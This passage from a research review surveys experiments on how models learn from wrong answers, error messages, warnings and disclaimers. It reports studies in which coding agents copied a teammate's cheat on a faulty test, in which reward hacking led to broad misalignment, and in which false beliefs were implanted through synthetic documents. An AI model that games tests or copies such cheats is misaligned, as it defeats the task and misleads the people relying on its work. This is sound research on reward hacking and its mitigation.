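These are natural logarithms, measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. On average, the failed call became 17.4 nats more likely, or about one nat for each token in the call. The copying term accounted for 83% of this increase. The meaning term was also positive, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely still, perhaps because it named the same tool and argument again. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the error message lowered the probability of the faulty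 program, but much less than copying raised it.

A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, but the starting probabilities were tiny. If the models always chose the most probable token, they would have written the exact faulty call in none of the cases before the failure and in 19% of cases after it. The probability rose in every model, but exact repetition occurred mostly in the SmolLM2 family, whose three models repeated the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. The other three models repeated it in 3%, 0% and 0%.

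Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks and make its own mistakes. In one task, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It got the conversion right, but the tool rejected its call to save the file, and the model made the identical call four more times until it ran out of steps. The table compares ways of handling failed calls.

| Handling of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
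|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Keep both and block the exact call during generation | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |

With only 24 tasks, most of these differences are uncertain, but the increase after deletion is too large to be chance. It also seems to contradict the results on contextual drag, where starting without a draft usually worked best. The results differ because Gumaan's model always took the most probable token, so when the software deleted the failure, the model received the same context and wrote the same call again. Cheng and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so each fresh start could turn out differently.

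The instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of the failed call in two of the models. Replacing the call with a description had a large effect, but a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the description's wording hardly mattered. This supports Gumaan's view that the text of the call causes most of the harm. But removing the call didn't make the agent solve more tasks. A model this small makes many other mistakes, such as saying it has cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to cancel it.

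### Cheating copied from a teammate

Agents that work in teams can see each other's bad solutions as well as their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

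When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and 94% cheated once they saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" there. Vaid then tested whether rejecting the cheat would stop this. An AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict also cheated.

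Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection, but the reviewer experiment had no matching group that saw a record without a cheat. In another experiment, 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when the record was empty, but 30 of 68 (44%) cheated without seeing any cheat when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. A rate of 34% is much higher than the first of these baselines but lower than the second. The label clearly matters, because agents in a direct comparison copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

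A cheat also differs from a wrong draft in mathematics because it passes the faulty test. An agent that sees a cheat rejected learns that the method is forbidden, which the instructions had already said, but not that it fails. Vaid offers two explanations for why cheats spread, that acceptance acts as permission and that the record shows agents how to cheat. The second would explain why rejected cheats still spread. In one experiment, agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases, and in 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no author or label.

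A specific warning from another agent worked better than a label in some conditions. When the record didn't label the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That fell to 18 of 84 when an honest teammate sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. But when the record labelled the cheat accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record, which would be the most direct way to measure their harm.

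### What the three effects share, and whether capability reduces them

In all three cases, the prompt contains a detailed answer that the model could reuse for its current task, and at most a short statement that the answer is bad. The answer gives the model tokens, steps or a method to copy, while the statement rules out one option without supplying another. A wrong answer to a different problem offers much less to copy, and *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) found that such answers widened a model's range of attempts during reinforcement learning. The mechanisms may differ between cases, however, because only Gumaan separated copying from meaning, and cheating depends partly on permission, which is not a factor in arithmetic.

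Contextual drag is much weaker in the best models tested, but size alone doesn't explain this. One wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 by 25 points and Qwen3-32B's by 24, and it lowered the larger Nemotron model's score slightly more than the smaller one's. The commercial models also had an advantage, because all the drafts came from weaker open-weight models. GPT-5 might be worse at rejecting its own mistakes, or those of an equally good model.

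For tool calls, the effect shrank from 23.9 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 13.9 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. The decline came from weaker copying, not from better use of the error messages. Nobody has made the same measurement on a frontier model.

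More capable models aren't consistently more or less likely to copy cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while several OpenAI models cheated in most cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models ten programs from a teammate that had learned to cheat on tests. All the programs had passed, and none carried a warning. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17%, and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Most of the open-weight models copied it less than 1% of the time.

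A model must be both able and willing to cheat, and greater capability guarantees only the ability. A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it saw the error message, it then used the teammate's cheat about a quarter of the time.

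## Experiments that train on wrong text marked as wrong

The warnings discussed so far were in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. A developer can also put warnings into training text, hoping that the model will learn what to avoid. But imitation training still rewards the model for producing the wrong text, and researchers have to train models to find out how much it also learns to produce such text in contexts without the warning.

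### Code with a warning attached

Programming guides often show insecure code under a label such as "do not use". In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether training on such labelled code teaches a model to avoid it. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on five kinds of text, each mixed with clean code, then asked the models for code such as database queries and login functions.

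| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about security flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

After training on insecure code marked as insecure, the model wrote insecure code 4.6 times as often as before, an increase too large to be due to chance.

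The evidence that the warning made no difference is weaker. Enkhbayar calls the rates of 76.7% and 83.3% statistically indistinguishable and concludes that warnings give essentially no protection. But every rate for insecure code is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that there may have been as few as 30 outputs per condition, in which case the comparison would be 23 insecure outputs against 25. With samples that small, the data are compatible with a warning that cuts the rate by 27 percentage points and with one that raises it by 14. The differences between the original model and the models trained on prose or on secure code could also be chance.

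Every output of the warned model included the warning. Training had rewarded both the words "DO NOT USE" and the code beneath them, so the model learned to produce both. Insecure code under a warning is a bad answer to someone who asked for a login function, but it is less dangerous than insecure code that looks sound. The constant warnings are odd, because Enkhbayar mixed in clean code to make the flagged code a small part of the data, and a model that imitated this mixture should have written warnings only occasionally. Perhaps the test requests resembled the flagged examples more than the clean ones. The experiment also doesn't show how often this model would write insecure code without the warning.

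Enkhbayar looked for a mechanism in a second model, Gemma 2 2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. One feature associated with running code activated at a strength of 150 to 180 on insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 on secure code. Enkhbayar infers that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it, but the measurement doesn't establish this. A model has to represent the insecure code to write a warning about it, just as Claude needed a concept's pattern to avoid mentioning the concept. Other features might still respond to the warning.

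Fifteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) mostly failed to undo the training. Telling the model to write secure code or act as a security expert had no effect. Warning it that its training might be compromised reduced the insecure code to 0%, but Enkhbayar considers this impractical because a developer would already have to know about the problem.

### False documents with disclaimers

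Both of Enkhbayar's models were small, and a larger one might make better use of a warning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to implant false facts, so an effective disclaimer would have been a problem for them.

The researchers chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to egregious (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They say the model believes a claim if its answers agree with the claim across many kinds of question. When the documents carried no disclaimers, the model came to believe most of the claims and still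 did after a four-turn debate with another model.

Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily noticed the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. After training on them, though, the model believed the more plausible claims about as much as it would have without the disclaimers. It believed the egregious claims less. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

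Disclaimers may have reduced belief in the egregious claims because that belief was fragile. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. On direct questions, belief in the plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, a quarter of the usual number, so a disclaimer could have made each document much less effective without changing the final result much. Repeating the test with a few thousand documents would show whether this happened.

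The researchers kept the model from believing even the plausible claims by training it on conversations instead of documents. The conversations had a system prompt that gave the false story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the model no longer held the belief. Other versions of the experiment show that both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend were necessary.

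| Format | Added text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Says the content is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Conversation | Says the content is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Document | Tells the model to pretend | None left for egregious claims, weaker on one test for others |
| Conversation | Tells the model to pretend | None left for any type of claim |

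Slocum and colleagues think a model told to pretend learns the false answers as part of a role, so its ordinary answers stay the same. This would also explain why the format matters, since Llama's earlier training taught it to follow a system prompt in a conversation, whereas an instruction at the top of a document is more text to predict.

Training text can also change a behaviour without containing any example of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues (not the Hu and colleagues who studied cheating in coding teams) studied this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from Anthropic. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but never demonstrated it. This training could make reward hacking either more or less common. The models had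 no hack to copy, so the change presumably came from how the documents described Claude, whereas a warning label on a piece of code doesn't describe the model's own behaviour.

### Training prompts that request the bad behaviour

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, a technique that two groups described in October 2025. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the same bad answers, and leaves the request out when people use the model. The loss still rewards the model for producing the bad answers, and the technique doesn't require correct answers alongside them.

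In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this with two harmless habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to arithmetic problems, all of which had both habits, and varied the system prompt. The table shows how often the model then displayed only one of the habits when the test prompt told it just to be helpful and concise.

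| System prompt during training | Capitalized English | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

After ordinary training, the model learned both to answer in Spanish and to capitalize its answers. When the training prompt had asked for Spanish, the model mostly answered in capitalized English in testing, although it had seen no English answers in training. But when the test prompt didn't ask it to be concise, only 35% of its answers were in capitalized English.

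The same method works on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause this: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider misalignment in all three. For insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that did not mention the errors failed.

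But these models still wrote insecure code without the training prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described general malice instead of the coding flaw. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mostly used prompts that described the narrow behaviour itself, and that behaviour did become less common.

In one of their four settings, they trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the exact value the visible test expected. During training, they prompted the model for code that would pass this test, and some prompts also specified that the code should fail on other inputs. The model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than after ordinary training on the same solutions. With two of the four prompts, it solved more problems than before training. The researchers think the model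 still learned from the cheating solutions how to follow instructions and write valid code. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to use only lowercase letters, worked much worse.

The other settings used sycophancy, toxic replies, and a false rule that restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance are positive. In the sycophancy setting, the model learned to praise users and confirm their solutions to arithmetic problems. Training prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise, but mostly left the model just as likely to confirm wrong solutions. Most prompts that said the user was right, or told the model to behave as if they were, reduced the false confirmations. A training prompt seems to protect mainly against the behaviour it describes.

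This also explains how a model can learn a bad behaviour thoroughly without becoming worse in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat in more than 99% of cases. Changing one line of the system prompt to present the cheating as acceptable reduced the model's final misalignment by 75% to 90%. The researchers hypothesise that a model associates cheating with other bad behaviour because the two appear together in its pretraining text, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

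### Why a request can work where a warning fails

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the bad answers less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training on a Spanish answer produces little error to correct, so there is less pressure to change how the model behaves in general.

To test the role of expectations, researchers first trained a model to speak German when told "You are Alice." They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the prompt, and it did not start speaking German in another role, "Bob", which it had learned to play in Spanish. The same prompt did not confine German to the Alice role in a model that had skipped the first stage and so had not learned to associate Alice with German. A similar test with capital letters worked less well.

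Wichers and colleagues express the idea as an equation. In simplified notation, it is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour without the training prompt, before and after training. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the behaviour in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the level the model shows before training when given the training prompt. The factor $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. The equation assumes that after training, the model matches the level in the data when given the training prompt.

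Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users 10% of the time, 90% of the training answers do so, and $k$ is 1. With an ordinary training prompt, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is also 10%, so training raises the model's rate by 80 points, to 90%. If the training prompt makes the untrained model agree 80% of the time, training raises the rate by only 10 points, to 20%.

In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with 32 combinations of traits and prompts, $k$ was close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes. The equation also predicts that the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it will protect against it. In the four main settings, the correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90. The programming experiment on Qwen2-7B doesn't fit this prediction, because none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet they still protected it.

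If the equation is roughly right, a prompt that forbids bad answers should be a poor choice for training on them. If "do not agree with wrong answers" lowers the untrained model's rate of bad answers from 10% to 5%, those answers become more surprising, and the equation predicts a rate of 95% after training instead of 90%. Applying the equation to prohibitions goes beyond its original purpose of choosing prompts that request the behaviour.

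A label such as "insecure code" should have the opposite effect, because it makes the insecure code after it easier to predict. Enkhbayar's warnings were of this kind, so they should have given some protection. The likely difference from inoculation prompting is that the loss covered these warnings, so the model learned to write them itself and recreated the context in which insecure code was the expected continuation. In inoculation prompting, the request is in the prompt. Tan and colleagues left the prompt out of the loss in their Qwen2.5 experiments, so the model didn't learn to write the request. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also masks the warning for this reason. A direct test would move Enkhbayar's warnings into the prompt and change nothing else.

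An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, comes close to this. They changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. But Tan and colleagues found that such a model still writes insecure code about as often as one trained without the educational context.

The disclaimers are harder to explain. The longer one summarized the false story before each document told it, so the false claims should have been easy to predict. Yet the model believed plausible false claims about as strongly as it did without the disclaimer. If the model was also trained to predict the disclaimer, the summary itself may have taught it those claims. Or predictability may matter less than whether the prompt gives the model a role or an instruction that explains its behaviour.

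Another result suggests that mentioning a word in the training prompt can sometimes be enough to stop a model from learning a preference. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the model on those lists. The share of the second copy's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Training prompts that mentioned owls prevented this increase, even one that told the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself.

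Inoculation also leaves the unwanted behaviour easy to bring back. Models that Tan and colleagues had protected against emergent misalignment became misaligned again with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree even with "You write secure code". Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, more willing to cheat on request and to follow harmful instructions than ordinary training on the same data did. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Small changes in wording can also matter, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Finally, a developer has to know what the bad behaviour is before training starts.

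### Toxic text that made later detoxification easier

The experiments so far were meant to limit the damage from bad text, but learning more about such text may also make a model easier to steer away from it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining one-billion-parameter models on filtered web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They attached no warnings to the posts and trained the models to predict them like any other text.

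They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful answers, with activation steering (as in the Taboo experiment, but away from toxicity), and with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general-purpose data. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), for models whose training data contained no 4chan text or 10% 4chan text.

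| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Before any of these methods were applied, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected if models imitate their training text. After each method, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it. The benefit was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO worked better when they first made the rejected answers more likely. Adding more toxic text did not always help, and steering worked best when about 10%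 of the training text was toxic.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to account for this. With strong steering, the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text was 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. But the 4chan model with weak steering had both lower toxicity on the two tests and lower loss (2.65 compared with 2.72) than the clean model with medium steering. So stronger steering doesn't fully explain the 4chan model's advantage.

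Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of length 1 that represents the concept. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something harmless, steering away from one also disturbs the other. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare type of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, they trained probes to detect toxic text from the activations. The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, though on average by only about one percentage point.

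The study leaves some doubt about how much of the benefit comes from toxicity, because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan text also trained on more text. Training a model with the same amount of polite forum discussion instead of 4chan text would help separate the effect of toxicity from that of extra, informal text. The models were also very small by current standards.

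The study also tests a labelling method from earlier work by Prabhumoye and colleagues, which marks each piece of pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and begins each test prompt with the non-toxic label. The method scored 18.99 on ToxiGen, much lower than the clean model's 41.40, but barely helped on RTP (30.09 compared with 31.15). Labelling can therefore help when good training text has its own label, which Enkhbayar's clean code lacked, and a developer can put that label in later prompts.

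### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

Developers who train a model on another model's written reasoning usually discard any solution with a wrong final answer. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, kept these solutions and trained a model to imitate them, without marking them as wrong or adding the right answers. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions to mathematics problems in one experiment and to questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU in another. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on three groups of tests.

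| Training problems | Solutions used | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Mathematics | Right | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Mathematics | Wrong | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
| Mathematics | Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |
| MMLU | Right | 50.44 | 64.96 | 57.29 |
| MMLU | Wrong | 54.05 | 62.16 | 58.00 |
| MMLU | Both | 50.46 | 65.20 | 57.47 |

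Training on wrong mathematics solutions improved the models' mathematics as much as training on right ones, and it raised their general reasoning scores by an average of 12 points more across five models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Training on wrong MMLU answers instead of right ones raised mathematics scores by an average of only 2 points across the five models, and usually lowered general reasoning scores, which included MMLU itself.

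Tian and colleagues argue that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many valid steps, and that wrong solutions are more varied than right ones. The training loss falls more slowly on wrong solutions, which may keep the model from memorizing a narrow template. A model trained on wrong mathematics solutions also spread its probability over more possible next words while reasoning, and used words like "maybe" and "wait" more often.

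It is less clear that the errors themselves helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the wrong mathematics solutions by type of error and put 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System", with only 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation. The name suggests problems with grading, in which case many of the "wrong" solutions may have been right or nearly right. Logical errors were the largest category (47%) among the wrong MMLU answers, where the benefit was smaller.

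Problem difficulty could also matter. Models fail more often on hard problems, so unless both sets covered the same problems, the wrong solutions probably came from harder ones. Answer format could also explain part of the large gap in general reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.74% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro after training on wrong mathematics solutions and 32.70% after training on right ones, even though the two versions were equally good at mathematics. Training only on right solutions might have made the model worse at giving answers in the form the test expects, much as formatting distorted the GSM8K scores that Cheng and colleagues corrected.

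Training on both kinds of solution gave almost the same general reasoning scores as training on wrong ones alone, so developers can keep the right solutions and still get the benefit. Tian and colleagues improved on the plain mixture by giving more weight to examples whose loss had fallen little since the previous pass through the data, whether or not their answers were right. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, this raised the general reasoning score from 65.60 to 67.25 and the mathematics score from 52.66 to 55.18. The method favoured wrong solutions early in training because the model was slow to learn them, and this slowness may be what made them useful.

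## Experiments that penalize wrong answers in training

Training a model to imitate a wrong answer makes that answer more likely, whatever else the model learns. Preference training and reinforcement learning can lower the wrong answer's probability directly, so they are often safer ways to show a model its mistakes. But lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, and in some experiments a worse answer became more likely.

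### Teaching a model to obey "do not discuss X"

Early chat models often discussed topics they had been instructed to avoid. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by training on preference pairs in which the rejected reply discusses the forbidden topic. In their example, a chatbot that advises on British universities is instructed not to mention American ones, and a user asks about Stanford.

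To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 list about 2,500 sets of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model, StableBeluga2-70B, wrote conversations in which a chatbot starts with the permitted rival and mentions the forbidden one in its last reply. The same model then criticized that reply and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted subject. The original reply became the rejected answer and the rewrite the preferred one. They made 162,000 conversations this way and used DPO to train two OpenHermes models, with the ban in the system prompt.

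They tested the models on rivals that did not appear in training. The table shows how often each model discussed the forbidden subject.

| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Without a ban, the trained models mentioned the subject about as often as before. So they had learned to obey bans in general, rather than to talk less about particular brands. The experiment doesn't show whether the rejected replies were necessary, because the researchers decided against imitation training on this data and so have no model trained only on the rewrites.

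Castricato and colleagues also write that banning a topic by name makes a model more likely to mention it. Their evidence for this is weak. The ban raised the rate of mentions by three percentage points in the untrained 7B model, made no difference in the 13B model, and lowered the rate in the other two models.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In the Taboo experiment, Gemma 3 4B used an exact forbidden word in only 2.6% of its clues under a ban, although it is smaller than either OpenHermes model and had no special training. However, avoiding a few words is easier than avoiding a subject that the user keeps raising.

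### How much a near miss teaches

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* reports an attempt to measure what wrong answers contribute separately from right ones. The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To choose among the options $a$ for a multiple-choice question $q$, they compared the two copies' log-probabilities:

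$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

Both copies learn by imitation, and the loss rewards the second copy for giving wrong answers. The subtraction happens only at test time, so strictly speaking, no loss here penalizes a wrong answer. Researchers can vary the number of wrong answers without changing anything else, but they can't easily use this method to generate text.

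They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending to a description. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
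| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, most of Mistral's gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight updates to the weights and added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The claim that a wrong answer can be worth ten right ones is based on this comparison and applies only to that short phase. The right answers were hardly necessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when the researchers replaced the first copy with the original, untrained model.

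A hundred wrong answers about flowers and chemical compounds can't contain the facts needed for a thousand other questions. The researchers conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. The second copy may also have learned what wrong options in these tests tend to look like, a particular concern for HellaSwag because its wrong endings are machine-written.

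To find out which wrong answers helped most, the researchers trained the second copy on three kinds. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the near miss was "salt water", one of the question's own wrong options. The irrelevant answer, "reduce the energy requirements", came from another science question, and the unrelated one, "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Training on right answers alone gave 66% accuracy. Near misses added the most, 15 points, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%. Since the unrelated answers contain no information about the science questions, about 4 of the 15 points may come from the subtraction itself. The other 11 seem to depend on the wrong answers being plausible or at least on topic.

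Changes in the probabilities the copies assigned to answers suggest why. Training on right answers barely lowered the probability of the most tempting wrong answer. Training on wrong answers raised the probability of such answers sharply and lowered that of right answers, although the second copy's fine-tuning data contained no right answers.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tests plausible mistakes with a loss that penalizes them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They rewarded it for a wrong final answer and added a bonus if a reward model and an AI judge rated its reasoning highly. They then built DPO pairs with its solutions as the rejected responses and each target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The three target models had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning.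 The table gives average scores on seven tests.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. The gains from plausible mistakes are 0.3 to 0.6 points, which doesn't match the 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract. They are also uneven, as the 7B model improved on ARC and two competition sets but got worse on three other tests. The harm from ordinary mistakes is clearer, at least in the 3B model, which lost more than four points. The main benefit of plausible mistakes may therefore be avoiding the damage that ordinary ones do.

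### When the preferred answer loses probability

In preference training, penalizing a near miss can also lower the probability of the preferred answer it resembles. *Unintentional Unalignment* named this fall likelihood displacement. Earlier work attributed it to long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning before DPO. To rule out these causes, the paper trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers.

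Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The model was first fine-tuned briefly on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO to prefer one token over another. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
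|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", such as the same word with a space before it. The researchers call this benign. In the first row, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes", which they call catastrophic.

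This can't happen in the table of independent logits from the worked example, where a contrastive step always helps the preferred answer. A real network computes each logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which summarizes the prompt, with a fixed-length vector that belongs to the token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If $w_z$ is the vector for token $z$, and the token vectors themselves stay the same, the logit of $z$ changes in proportion to

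$$w_z \cdot (w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, −1) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". The first number roughly represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2), so the logit of "No" changes by −3 + 2 = −1, that of "Never" by −6 and that of "Yes" by +5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained the most. The subtraction cancels much of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" both express.

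For longer answers, the researchers derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the network's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

This resembles the formula from Mouiche and Bahi, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients and the sign reversed. A high score means the push against the rejected answer will probably outweigh the push towards the preferred one.

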